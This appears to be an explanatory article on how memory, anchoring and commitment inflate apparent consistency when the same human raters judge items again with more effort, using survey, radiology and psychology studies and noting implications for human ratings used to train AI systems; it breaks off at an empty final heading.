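# Carryover and commitment effects when the same rater judges an item again with more effort

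## What does it show when a rater works harder on an item and keeps the same verdict?

Teachers marking essays, radiologists reading scans and referees assessing papers sometimes judge the same item twice, first quickly and then with more care. Researchers use these repeat judgements to find out whether verdicts settle as people put in more effort. But raters who have already judged an item may remember their first verdict, want to stand by it, or start from it. *Carryover* is any effect that judging an item once has on the rater's later verdict, and it can make a verdict look settled when the rater has only repeated it.

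Suppose a research team collects written answers to factual questions and asks raters to accept or reject each one after reading it for one minute. Later, the team gives the same raters the same answers, with an hour for each, a search engine, and an instruction to check every claim. Each answer is an *item*, and each "accept" or "reject" is a *verdict*, though in other studies the verdict is a score. The two rounds use different *effort levels*, meaning fixed allowances of time, tools and required care. This study is a *same-rater escalation* because each rater judges the same item at a low effort level and then at a higher one. If the team had given the hour to people who had never seen the answers, the study would have been a *fresh-rater design*.

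The team will want to know how many individual verdicts changed and which way the verdicts moved overall. *Within-rater stability* is the share of a rater's verdicts that stay the same from one effort level to the next, and the *flip rate* is the share that change. The *net shift* is the change in the overall share of a given verdict, regardless of which raters changed their verdicts. Verdicts can flip without producing a net shift. If a hundred answers go from accept to reject and another hundred go from reject to accept, there are two hundred flips and no net shift. *Convergence* means that verdicts approach a settled answer as effort rises, for reasons other than repetition of earlier verdicts. High stability and a small net shift are consistent with both convergence and carryover.

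This question matters partly because developers train and test AI systems on human ratings, many of which are quick. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of two ways of grading, the median judgement took 1.92 minutes when raters chose between two outputs and 4.73 minutes when they filled in a rubric. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project when they compared an AI system's work with a human's. The experts in *GDPval* (2025) took over an hour per comparison on average, but agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements and that developers should find out whether ratings reflect real preferences before combining them. Later judgements may also differ from immediate ones. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues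 (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate an AI system's advice at once and again after acting on it, and most of the changes in their trust ratings were decreases. If careful judgement would overturn the quick ratings, or would keep changing, developers are training on the wrong target.

### Four reasons for an unchanged verdict

A rater might reject an answer after a minute and reject it again after an hour for several reasons. The answer may be plainly wrong, so that nearly anyone would reject it however long they looked. The rater may have a fixed dislike of something in it and consistently reject it, while a colleague would accept it. The rater may have been close to guessing both times and happened to guess the same way. Or the rater may have remembered rejecting it. The data look identical in all four cases, but the unchanged verdict is evidence of convergence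 only in the first, because only in that case does it show what other careful people would conclude.

Clear items produce steadier verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to a query and marked one as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Random guessing would give somewhat less than 50% because of the "about the same" option, so the slight preferences were weak but probably not random. The researchers excluded the slight preferences when they tested models.

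A rater's personal slant is harder to spot because it produces verdicts as steady as those for a clear item. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, a review that pooled earlier studies of workplace appraisal, put the average reliability between supervisors rating overall performance at .52, and in every case raters agreed less with each other than with themselves. *Reliability of the test of gross motor development*, a review of studies in which observers score children's movement skills, found a similar pattern and attributed it to the rater's subjectivity. *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* points out that rater effects in appraisal are systematic, not random error, so repeated ratings from one person will not average them out.

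Ghafouri and colleagues give an example of how a rater's slant can be mistaken for reliability. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each applies their own reading consistently and would do well on a retest, but they will keep disagreeing. Keeping only the most consistent raters can also change the verdict as well as reduce the noise. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half.

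*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how the reasons for an unchanged verdict get mixed up in practice. Annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reversed order. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original, which the paper interprets as high within-annotator stability. But agreement between annotators was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .606 for similarity of form, .373 for overall similarity and .329 for similarity of meaning. If the pairs had been clear, annotators would presumably have agreed more about meaning. Some of the stability probably came from slant, or from carryover that outlasted the delay. Some of it came from counting any rating within one point as stable, since two ratings drawn at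 random from a five-point scale are that close 52% of the time, and more often if people favour the middle.

When there are only two possible verdicts, a rater will often give the same one twice by chance. If raters accept 60% of the answers after a minute and 45% after an hour, and a rater's two verdicts on an answer are unrelated, they will still accept 27% of the answers both times (0.60 × 0.45) and reject 22% both times (0.40 × 0.55), so 49% of the verdicts will match.

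A rater's verdict can also change by chance. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes a fingerprint analyst who looks at the same print twice, with no new information, and declares a match one time and an inconclusive result the other. Kahneman calls this noise, and it is common. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six moral dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, and changed the characters' names to make the repeat harder to notice. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, annotators who labelled 72 sentences again after a week agreed with themselves 77% to 80% of the time, and the group with detailed instructions did slightly worse than the group with minimal ones. Neither study gave people more time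 or better tools on the second occasion. So when a rater works harder on an item and changes the verdict, the extra effort may not be the cause.

That leaves carryover, which takes several forms. A rater may remember the earlier verdict and repeat it to save effort. A rater may also stick to it in order to be consistent, or to appear so, which is a *commitment effect*. Or the rater may start from the earlier verdict and adjust too little, which is *anchoring*. Any of these can make a hesitant judgement look firm. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* gives the example of someone who hesitates when a pollster asks "Is Bill Clinton trustworthy?" and then hears the same question again. She would probably repeat her answer, perhaps with some surprise at the question, but without showing her earlier hesitation.

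In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) distinguish three explanations for a repeated survey answer: stable opinion, chance and memory. They don't need a separate category for bias, because an opinion survey is meant to measure the respondent's own settled view. But when a rater judges whether an answer deserves acceptance, the rater's settled view may be only a persistent personal bias.

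### The assumption of independent measurements

Researchers usually measure a person's consistency by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers. This comparison is valid only if the two measurements are independent. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) lists several methods that rest on this assumption, from test-retest correlations to experiments that ask the same question before and after a treatment.

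In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a thought experiment that became part of the standard theory of mental tests. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) examines it in detail. A researcher asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, repeating this many times. Mr. Brown isn't certain how he feels, so his answers vary. The theory defines his "true score" as the average over endless unconnected repetitions, which here is the proportion of favourable answers, and treats any single observed score as the true score plus an error.

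Without the brainwashing, the definition is hard to justify. People learn, get tired and become familiar with the procedure, so each answer depends partly on the ones before. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a long run of truly independent observations on the same unit does not exist, although "almost independent" ones do. Rolls of a die are close enough to independent for practical purposes, but a person's answers are much less so when they have just given an opinion.

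In the study of written answers, the brainwashing would have to happen between the one-minute judgement and the one-hour judgement. It would have to erase the first verdict and the rater's memory of reaching it, but leave the rater's knowledge and standards unchanged. The rater would then repeat the whole process from the start, which Rettig and Struminskaya describe as understanding the question, retrieving the relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing a response. Real raters can instead retrieve the judgement they have already formed, or form a new one and then edit it to fit the old one.

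Researchers sometimes acknowledge that memory of the first session probably affected their results. *Consistency and test–retest reliability of stepping tests*, a study of how high older adults can step and how high they think they can, reports that its raters were not blind to the first results and might have remembered them. It says the participants were more likely to have remembered their own first performance, and that this may have inflated the reliability of their self-assessments. The two sessions were at least three weeks apart.

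Another response is to stop repeating items. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, argues that test-retest checks introduce several kinds of bias and proposes testing consistency by transitivity instead. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the rater has no earlier verdict on A and C to copy. This works well enough for testing consistency at one level of effort, but it doesn't show whether another hour of work would have changed any of the three preferences.

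### What copying does to the numbers

A simple model shows how far carryover can distort a result. Let *c* be the *copying share*, the fraction of second verdicts that merely repeat the first. The remaining verdicts are the ones the raters would have reached with no memory of the first round. Among these a fraction *a* match the first verdict anyway, because the item is clear, because of slant, or by chance. Then:

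observed agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

Take *a* = 0.70 and *c* = 0.40. Out of 1,000 second verdicts, 400 are copies and match automatically. The other 600 are new, and 70% of them, or 420, match as well. That makes 820 matches, an observed agreement of 0.82. Without carryover 30% of the verdicts would have flipped, and the team sees only 18%. (The 0.70 is invented but not outlandish, given the retest figures above, which ran from about 59% to 80%. Those figures may contain some carryover of their own.)

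The net shift shrinks by the same factor. Suppose an hour of untainted work would lower acceptance from 60% to 45%. The copied verdicts keep the old acceptance rate of 60% and the new ones average 45%, so the team observes 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 45% = 51%. Acceptance falls by 9 points instead of 15. The figures for 1,000 answers are as follows.

| | No carryover | 40% of second verdicts copied |
|---|---|---|
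| Accepted after a minute | 600 | 600 |
| Changed from accept to reject | 225 | 135 |
| Changed from reject to accept | 75 | 45 |
| Accepted after an hour | 450 | 510 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 18% |
| Net shift | −15 points | −9 points |

In both columns, three answers move from accept to reject for every one that moves the other way. If the team only wants to know whether extra care makes raters stricter, repeat raters will give the right answer, but with fewer flips to base it on.

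Copying distorts the size of the effect, and the team cannot recover the true size from the agreement figure alone. An observed agreement of 0.82 is consistent with no copying and *a* = 0.82, with *c* = 0.40 and *a* = 0.70, or with *c* = 0.64 and *a* = 0.50. In the last case, second verdicts that are not copied match the first ones only half the time. Choosing among these possibilities requires separate information about *c*, such as how much of their earlier verdicts raters remember.

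The problem gets worse with more than two effort levels. Suppose the team adds steps, and without carryover 30% of verdicts would flip at every step, so the verdicts never settle. Now suppose the copying share grows as raters get used to giving the same verdict on the same answer, from 20% at the first repeat to 40% at the second and 60% at the third. The observed flip rates would be 24%, 18% and 12%. On a plot, this would look like a smooth approach to a settled answer, but the decline would come entirely from repetition. A constant copying share would be less harmful here, because the flip rates would be too low but would not fall from step to step, so they would not look like convergence.

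### The version for scores

When raters give scores instead of accepting or rejecting, carryover and commitment effects distort the test-retest correlation. In Mr. Brown's equation, each observed score is a true score plus an error. *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure* defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score, so the errors average zero.

Suppose that true scores vary from item to item exactly as much as errors do. If the errors in the two rounds are unrelated, half of the variance in each set of scores is common to both, and the correlation between the rounds is 0.50. But a rater who was too generous to an answer in the first minute may remember the score and be too generous again an hour into the second round. Let *r* be the correlation between the two errors. With true and error variance both equal to 1 and *r* = 0.5:

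correlation = (true variance + *r* × error variance) / (true variance + error variance) = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.75

A reader who took the 0.75 at face value would conclude that error variance was a third of true variance, when the two are equal. Schwarz and colleagues describe this overestimate as expected when respondents remember their answers and try to be consistent with them. Rettig and Struminskaya add that inflated consistency also makes researchers underestimate real changes and the effects of treatments. The extra hour in an escalation is such a treatment, so its effect would be underestimated too.

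The copying formula applies here too, with the error correlation *r* in place of the copying share. If the scores would have had a correlation of *R* without carryover, carryover inflates it to *r* + (1 − *r*)*R*.

Even without carryover, the correlation between a rater's first and second scores has two limitations. First, a lasting slant counts as part of the true score, which is only the average of what this particular rater would give. A permanent dislike of long answers therefore legitimately raises the correlation, but it is no evidence that anyone else would agree. Second, a uniform shift, such as the hour of checking taking ten points off every score, leaves the correlation unchanged, so the team also has to compare the averages.

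### What the model takes for granted

The copying model treats every second verdict as either a pure copy or entirely new, whereas a rater who anchors blends the first score with a fresh judgement. If raters give the first score 40% of the weight and the fresh judgement 60%, their average shows the same fraction of the true change as that of a group in which 40% copy outright. But with equal true and error variance and unrelated errors, the correlation between first and second scores is about 0.80 under anchoring and 0.70 under copying. A copying share estimated from a correlation may therefore be badly wrong if the raters were actually anchoring.

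Under the model, raters are also as likely to copy an acceptance as a rejection, and those who don't copy are unaffected by the first round. Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone who noticed an error in the first minute starts the hour with an advantage. Someone who takes the second request as a hint that the first verdict was wrong may change the verdict for that reason alone, a form of carryover that no copying share can represent.

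The most important assumption is that copying is unrelated to how clear the item is. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are clear, and 90% of second verdicts on them would match the first if raters didn't copy. The other half are unclear, and only 50% would match. The average is still 0.70. Suppose too that the whole fall in acceptance comes from the unclear answers. Raters still copy 40% of verdicts overall, but the copying may be split differently between clear and unclear answers.

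| Where the copying falls | Observed flip rate | Acceptance after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 30% | 45% |
| Evenly on all answers | 18% | 51% |
| On 80% of the clear answers and none of the unclear | 26% | 45% |
| On 80% of the unclear answers and none of the clear | 10% | 57% |

Copying a verdict that would have stayed the same anyway loses almost no information, but copying on unclear answers hides most of what the hour would have revealed. The observed flip rate is (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*), with both taken as averages, plus the covariance between copying and clarity across items. The covariance is positive when raters copy mainly on clear items and negative when they copy mainly on unclear ones. The team therefore can't recover the true flip rate from the overall copying share alone. If it knew that *c* was exactly 0.40 and divided its observed flip rate by 0.60 to undo the copying,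 it would get 43% in the third row and 17% in the fourth, when the right figure is 30% in both.

There is some reason to hope that the third row is closer to real life. Rettig and Struminskaya report several studies in which people remembered their extreme answers better, though they also cite one that found no such effect and another that found the opposite. Extreme answers may go with strong opinions and clear cases. If raters do remember emphatic verdicts better, then some of the gap between "much better" and "slightly better" in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may be due to memory rather than to how clear the cases were.

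But a rater can remember a verdict without relying on it. Raters can reject an obviously wrong answer again without consulting memory, whereas a rater who is stuck on a hard answer has far more use for the earlier verdict. This points to the fourth row, which is also the difficult one to detect. In that row, verdicts on clear answers flip 10% of the time because the answers are clear, and verdicts on unclear answers flip 10% of the time because raters copied most of their earlier verdicts. A team that sorted its results by difficulty would find verdicts on hard and easy answers equally stable.

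## How much of their earlier verdicts do raters remember, and does remembering change the next one?

The copying share depends on how many raters remember their first verdict when they give the second. Survey researchers have the best evidence, because they often ask the same people the same question twice. Van Meurs and Saris (1990) found a way to separate memory from stable opinion, and later researchers have largely adopted it.

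The *claimed-recall method* estimates how much memory helps people repeat an earlier answer. Near the end of a questionnaire, researchers show people a question from the beginning and ask whether they remember their exact answer. People who say yes try to repeat it, and people who say no guess. Correct guesses are probably due to stable opinions and luck. These should help the people who say they remember just as often, so the researchers subtract the second group's success rate from the first group's and attribute the difference to memory.

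### From success rates to a copying share

Schwarz and colleagues asked 115 students and former students in Barcelona how difficult or easy they found it to deal with important problems in their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, 76 of them said they remembered their answer, and about 50 of those (66%) reproduced it correctly. Of the 39 who said they didn't remember, about 19 (49%) did. Overall, 60% reproduced their answer. If the 76 had done only as well as the 39, about 37 would have been right instead of 50, so memory accounts for about 13 of their correct answers, or 17 percentage points.

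The 17% is a share of the people who said they remembered, and it equals 11% of everyone in the study. It understates the copying share because it leaves out people who knew their earlier answer but would have given it again anyway. The formula from the copying model includes them. If 49% would have matched without memory and 66% did match, then *c* = (0.66 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or one third. By this estimate, a third of the people who said they remembered actually knew their earlier answer. The rest either matched because of a stable opinion or chance, or did not match.

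Van Meurs and Saris had found a much larger effect in a Dutch panel of 1,537 people, who answered six questions about political parties and public services and tried to reproduce their answers about nine minutes later. In *Memory Effects*, Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023) repeated the exercise with 1,858 members of a German panel, using questions about the environment and a gap of about 20 minutes. Respondents correctly reproduced 60.8% of their answers, almost the same share as in Barcelona. In *Differences in measurement quality depending on recall*, Revilla, Höhne and Rettig (2022) asked members of the same German panel about their trust in parliament and varied the answer scale. The last column of the table applies the copying formula to each result.

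| Question and answer scale | Correct among those who said they remembered | Correct among those who said they didn't | Difference | Implied share of the first group who knew their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel, parties and services, 10 points | 70% | 36% | 34 points | 53% |
| Barcelona students, life problems, 11 points | 66% | 49% | 17 points | 33% |
| German panel, environment, 11 points | 64% | 44% | 20 points | 36% |
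| German panel, trust in parliament, 11 points | 63% | 48% | 15 points | 29% |
| German panel, trust in parliament, 7 points | 76% | 60% | 16 points | 40% |
| German panel, trust in parliament, 9 points, typed | 42% | 38% | 4 points | 6% |

Later summaries have confused the Dutch figures. The 70% success rate covers only people who said they remembered their answer. Schwarz and colleagues report a rate of 57% to 72% across all respondents, depending on the question, but Rettig and colleagues give 70% as the figure for all respondents. Rettig (2022), in *Respondent and Response Behavior in Online Panel Surveys*, reports that about 40% could still repeat their answer after two weeks. The same passage applies the 70% to respondents in general, so it is unclear whether the 40% covers everyone or only those who claimed to remember. Either way, a good part of the 40% would reflect stable opinion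 and luck rather than memory.

The number of options on the scale also affects the difference between the groups. Revilla and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a five-point scale in which about 90% of people said they remembered their answer, about 88% got it right, and the estimated memory effect was only about 7 points. With five options, most people match anyway, so memory can't raise the match rate much, but the copying formula still gives a share of nearly 40%. Accept-or-reject verdicts have only two options, so there could also be a lot of copying even if the difference between the groups is small.

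Among people who typed a number in a box, those who said they remembered their earlier answer had almost no advantage over those who did not. Among people who clicked on a visible scale, the advantage was clear, perhaps because they remembered a place on the screen more than a number. The scales also differed in length and wording, so typing may not fully explain the difference. But Revilla and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the estimate ranged from 2 to 14 points depending on whether people picked their earlier answer from the scale or had to write it down. A team that wants its raters to forget their scores might have them type their answers.

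### What the method can get wrong

The subtraction assumes that, without memory, people who say they remember their answers would have repeated them as often as people who say they don't. This is doubtful, because people with firm views may be more likely both to say they remember and to give the same answer twice. Suppose nobody remembers anything, but those who say they remember have firm opinions and repeat their answers 70% of the time, while the others have vaguer opinions and repeat their answers 50% of the time. The subtraction would then give a memory effect of 20 points when the true effect is zero.

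There are signs that the two groups differ in this way. Revilla and colleagues divided people by whether they claimed to remember their earlier answers and whether they were right, then measured how strongly their trust in parliament correlated with their trust in the police and the legal system. The correlations already differed between the groups the first time people answered, when they had no earlier answers to remember.

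Extreme answers also suggest that the method counts some firm opinions as memory. In the environment study by Rettig and colleagues, about a sixth of the answers were at one end of the scale. People said they remembered 96% of these and got 85% right, compared with 56% right for the other answers. Without the extreme answers, the memory effect falls from 20 points to between 12 and 17. The result is a range because the published counts don't show how many of the correct extreme answers came from people who said they remembered. Some of the fall may still be genuine memory, since the end of a scale is easy to remember.

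The method can also underestimate the effect of memory. Schwarz and colleagues point out that some people may say they don't remember to avoid a follow-up question. If they do remember, they raise the comparison group's success rate and make the memory effect look smaller, as do people with a faint memory that they don't trust enough to claim.

In the two studies with an 11-point scale and a 20-minute gap, about a third of the people who said they remembered their earlier answer recalled it wrongly, though many may have missed by only a point or two. In a rating study, someone who copies a misremembered score would appear to have changed their mind. Carryover would then produce a flip, which the copying model does not allow for.

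### Which verdicts people remember

Rettig and colleagues randomly assigned people to questions about beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and kept the topics as similar as they could. For example, one belief question asked how likely people thought it was that they could help save the environment by buying environmentally friendly products. The matching attitude question asked how acceptable they would find it to pay more for such products, and the behaviour question asked how often they paid attention to whether what they bought was environmentally friendly. People reproduced 53% of their answers about beliefs, 64% about attitudes and 65% about behaviour. The memory effects were about 10, 27 and 23 points, respectively. People claimed to remember their answers at nearly the same rate for all three types, between 83% and 86%, so their claims were a poor guide to which answers they remembered.

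A verdict on whether a written answer is accurate is closest to a belief, which would put it at the lower end. A verdict on whether the answer is well written or helpful is closer to an attitude. If the survey results carry over to rating, a team should expect raters to copy their earlier verdicts more when they judge quality than when they check facts. But a rater who has spent an hour checking an answer will surely remember more about it than a survey respondent remembers about a question that took seconds.

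What people do between the two judgments also affects how much they remember, though the evidence is mixed. Van Meurs and Saris estimated that memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the intervening questions were on similar topics, and after about 80 minutes when they were on different ones. These estimates leave out people who had given extreme answers. Faster forgetting after similar questions would help rating studies, in which people judge many similar items in a row. Schwarz and colleagues tried to use the same principle to make people forget. After the test question, half of their participants spent a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, and some of the sentences contained fragments of the question and its possible answers.

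The sentence task didn't make people forget their answers. Of those who did it, 75% later said they remembered their answer, compared with 58% of the others, and they were no worse at reproducing it. Their estimated memory effect was larger, at 26 points against 10, although a difference of that size could be chance in such a small study. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the sentences may have reminded people of the question. Memory tasks with unrelated numbers or words didn't reduce memory in the five-point experiment either. The Barcelona students were no worse at remembering their answers after 30 minutes than after 11. Waiting longer is the obvious alternative, and Rettig and Struminskaya have applied the claimed-recall method after four months.

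### Knowing a verdict and using it

All of these estimates come from asking people to reproduce their earlier answer, not to give a fresh opinion. The shares in the table therefore show how many people could have copied their earlier answer, and probably fewer would have. Rettig and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on whether remembering an answer changes how people respond.

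Rettig points out that people who remember an answer might use it as a starting point for further thought instead of copying it, as in "I gave this party a 7 last year, but I like it a bit more now." Like copying, this makes the two answers more alike, but it may make the second one more accurate, because the person has a reason for any change. Whether raters copy or reconsider may depend on how much they want to be consistent.

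A few researchers have tested whether remembering an earlier answer affects the next one. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by McKelvie, who had people repeat cognitive tasks after three weeks and gave them different instructions about how far to rely on memory of their earlier answers. He concluded that recall did not seriously inflate test-retest reliability. Revilla and colleagues asked most people the trust questions a second time, on a different scale, and looked at measurement quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion being measured. If people who remember their answers copy them, measurement quality should look too high in that group, but it didn't. On the 11-point scale at the start of the survey, for instance, quality was 0.90 among people who said they remembered and were right, and 0.94 among people who said they didn't remember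 but were right anyway. However, because the scale changed, people couldn't simply repeat a number, whereas a rater who sees the same accept and reject buttons twice can repeat the earlier verdict.

### Radiologists who see the same image twice

Radiology is a closer parallel, because radiologists give verdicts on items and researchers often show them the same items again. Haygood and Evans, in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, describe an observer's memory as essential to some studies but a potential source of damaging bias in others. Memory of a particular image can presumably bias a repeated reading only if the radiologist recognises the image, and radiologists are rather bad at recognising images they have seen before.

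In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read ten chest radiographs without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, they saw twelve more, six of which were follow-up images of patients from the first session. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before, but also 20% of those they hadn't. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Identical images might have been easier to recognise than follow-ups. Many of the correct answers must have been guesses. If the radiologists claimed to remember forgotten patients as often as new ones, they actually recognised only about 37% of the patients they had seen before.

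Recognition was also weak when the images were identical. Twenty-four experienced radiologists at two centres saw 20 repeated chest radiographs among new ones, and rated how sure they were that they had seen each image before. On average, they rated 2.5 of the repeats as "definitely" seen before at one centre and 4.9 at the other, which is close to what random use of the six-point scale would give. They did better on images with striking abnormalities, including abnormalities unrelated to the task.

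In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge*, Haygood, Liu and colleagues used a layout that can test whether radiologists are more consistent on images they recognise. Thirteen radiologists read 60 chest radiographs in two sets of 40, so 20 images appeared in both sets. When 13 radiologists looked for lung nodules under this kind of arrangement, with a few days between sets, recognition had little connection with consistency. Researchers compared the two in six ways, for example by counting or leaving out images that a radiologist had only "possibly" recognised. Only one comparison gave a borderline result (p = 0.04), with slightly more consistency on recognised images. If recognition made no difference and the six tests were independent, at least one would reach that level about 22% of the time. The tests shared data, so the true figure is lower, but the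 result is still weak.

In another experiment, 24 radiologists judged the position of a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, and judged the same images again one to three days later. They were slightly more consistent on the images they did not recognise, although the difference was not significant. Images that are easy to recognise may also be easier to judge, which would raise consistency on the recognised ones even without carryover, so these results count against a large carryover effect.

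These studies don't rule out a moderate effect of memory. Suppose radiologists would agree with themselves 70% of the time without memory, and copy a third of their verdicts on images they recognise. Agreement on those images would rise to 80%. Thirteen radiologists who each reread 20 images produce 260 pairs of readings. If they recognised half of the images, the margin of error on the difference in agreement between recognised and unrecognised images would be about 11 points either way, so the researchers could easily miss a 10-point effect. The catheter experiment had 480 pairs and a margin of about 8 points. If a quarter of the "recognised" images are lucky guesses, as the figures from Fink and colleagues suggest, the observed difference will be even smaller.

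### Influence without recognition

The comparison is also flawed because the radiologists had seen every repeated image before, including the ones they failed to recognise. If a first look affects the second verdict without conscious memory, it could raise consistency equally for recognised and unrecognised images. The near-identical consistency is therefore compatible with either no carryover or carryover that doesn't depend on recognition.

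The survey studies also miss influence that people are unaware of. In the studies with a 20-minute gap, between 44% and 49% of the people who said they didn't remember their first answer still reproduced it exactly on an 11-point scale. Random guessing would give 9%. Stable opinion probably explains most of this, and people avoid some parts of a scale, which makes guessing easier. But the first answer could also leave a vague sense that a particular option feels right. The claimed-recall method attributes all of these matches to opinion or luck, so it counts any unnoticed influence as part of the baseline and leaves it out of the result.

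Practice can carry over even when people don't remember their answers. Schwarz and colleagues cite research on neuropsychological tests in which practice still affected scores after 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who has worked out how to approach a problem may do it better the next time without recalling the solution. Similarly, a rater who once found a weak step in an argument may spot it sooner on a second reading, even if they have forgotten their verdict. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with people who have never seen the item, because asking raters what they remember won't reveal it.

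### Showing people their earlier answer

Some survey designers make remembering unnecessary by showing people their earlier answer and asking whether it has changed, a technique called *dependent interviewing*. They mostly use it for facts, such as whether someone has a job. According to Rettig and colleagues, the aim is to save people effort and avoid recording changes that are only measurement error, but experiments have found that people then report too little change. Some apparently agree with the old answer without checking whether it still holds.

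Interviewers remind people of their earlier answers because people who get no reminder can report too much change. For example, a survey might interview people every January about each month of the previous year. Someone who has forgotten when they changed jobs may report the new job for the whole year. If they reported the old job for the whole of the year before, they will appear to have changed jobs on 1 January. Across thousands of people, reported changes cluster at the boundary between the periods covered by two interviews, which survey researchers call a *seam effect*. Reminders help prevent false changes at this boundary but may hide some real ones.

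The same trade-off applies to raters. Suppose an hour of checking gives raters good reason to change 100 of 1,000 verdicts, and another 150 would flip by chance if the raters didn't know their earlier verdicts. Without a reminder, the team would count 250 flips, though only 100 were justified. If the raters could see their earlier verdicts, the chance flips might disappear, but the raters might also leave 40 of the 100 bad verdicts unchanged, and the team would count only 60 flips.

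A team can measure how much a reminder alters verdicts on its task by showing a random half of its raters their earlier verdicts and comparing the two halves. Because the split is random, firm opinions and easy images can't explain the difference, whereas they can when researchers sort raters by what they claim to remember. The comparison would understate the full effect of knowing the earlier verdict, because some raters in the other half would remember theirs anyway.

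## Why would a rater hold to a first verdict while thinking harder?

People often keep a first verdict when they could change it, even if an hour of checking has turned up a serious error. Psychologists and economists have found several reasons for this, including commitment, anchoring, and a tendency to give new evidence less weight than it deserves. These produce different patterns in the data, and a precaution that weakens one may have no effect on another.

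### Commitment

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), asked students to say which of three lines matched a given line. The task was easy, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other three participants appeared to agree on a plainly wrong answer. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel that the experimenters controlled. Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw the lights. Each student did two series of trials and so had 24 chances to go along with a wrong answer.

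| What the student did before seeing the others' answers | Students | Average errors in the group's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 13 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial | 11 | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect | 11 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet to hand in | 13 | 1.38 |

People almost never make these errors when they judge alone, so nearly every error came from a student abandoning a correct first judgement. Signing a sheet prevented 77% of the errors, while the erasable pad, which only the student would see, prevented 34%. So people hold to a first verdict more when others will see it, but they also do so when nobody else knows about it.

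Students held to their first judgments as well after writing them on an unsigned sheet as on a signed one, which is odd if commitment depends on an audience. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students felt others could see what they had written and couldn't erase. If so, raters who are promised anonymity may still hold to a first verdict that is saved on the screen.

Commitment helped in this experiment because the people pressing for a change were wrong. In a rating study, a rater would change a verdict because of an hour of checking, which is usually a good reason. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested what happens when the later information is useful. They paid 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. At first, 28 of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the other 26 only looked at the bowl for about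 as long. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615 before giving a final estimate.

The hint was good, since only 5 of the 28 had made a first estimate closer to the truth. But only about 28% of those who had written an estimate finished within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of the others. The final estimates of those who had written one down were also 512 peas further from the truth on average, which cost them money.

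Commitment may not explain all of this. People who only looked at the bowl may never have settled on a number, in which case they would have relied on the hint because they had nothing better. A written estimate can also act as an anchor. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down an initial estimate made final beliefs less accurate. They concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explains the effect well, which fits the result with the erasable pad.

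There is clearer evidence that an audience strengthens this desire. In another of the 2011 experiments, people looked at a text for up to a minute and then estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in it. They did the same for a second text, knowing that it contained the same number. One group of 72 earned money only for accuracy. Another 64 could also win €10 if a third person, who would see only the gap between their two estimates, chose them for a further task. The average gap was 54 in the first group and 17 in the second. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.37 in the first group and 0.94 in the second. By the formula for correlated errors, an extra error correlation of about 0.90 would produce this difference.

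The people choosing had reason to look for consistency, because in the group paid only for accuracy, those with smaller gaps between their estimates were also more accurate. In the group competing to be chosen, this link disappeared, presumably because inaccurate people had made their estimates match too. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) describe the same incentive in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*: people try to show consistency because it usually goes with skill and others therefore value it. A team that tells raters it will check their consistency, or keeps only the most consistent ones, gives them a reason to repeat their earlier answers and makes the check less informative.

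### When a committed rater gives way

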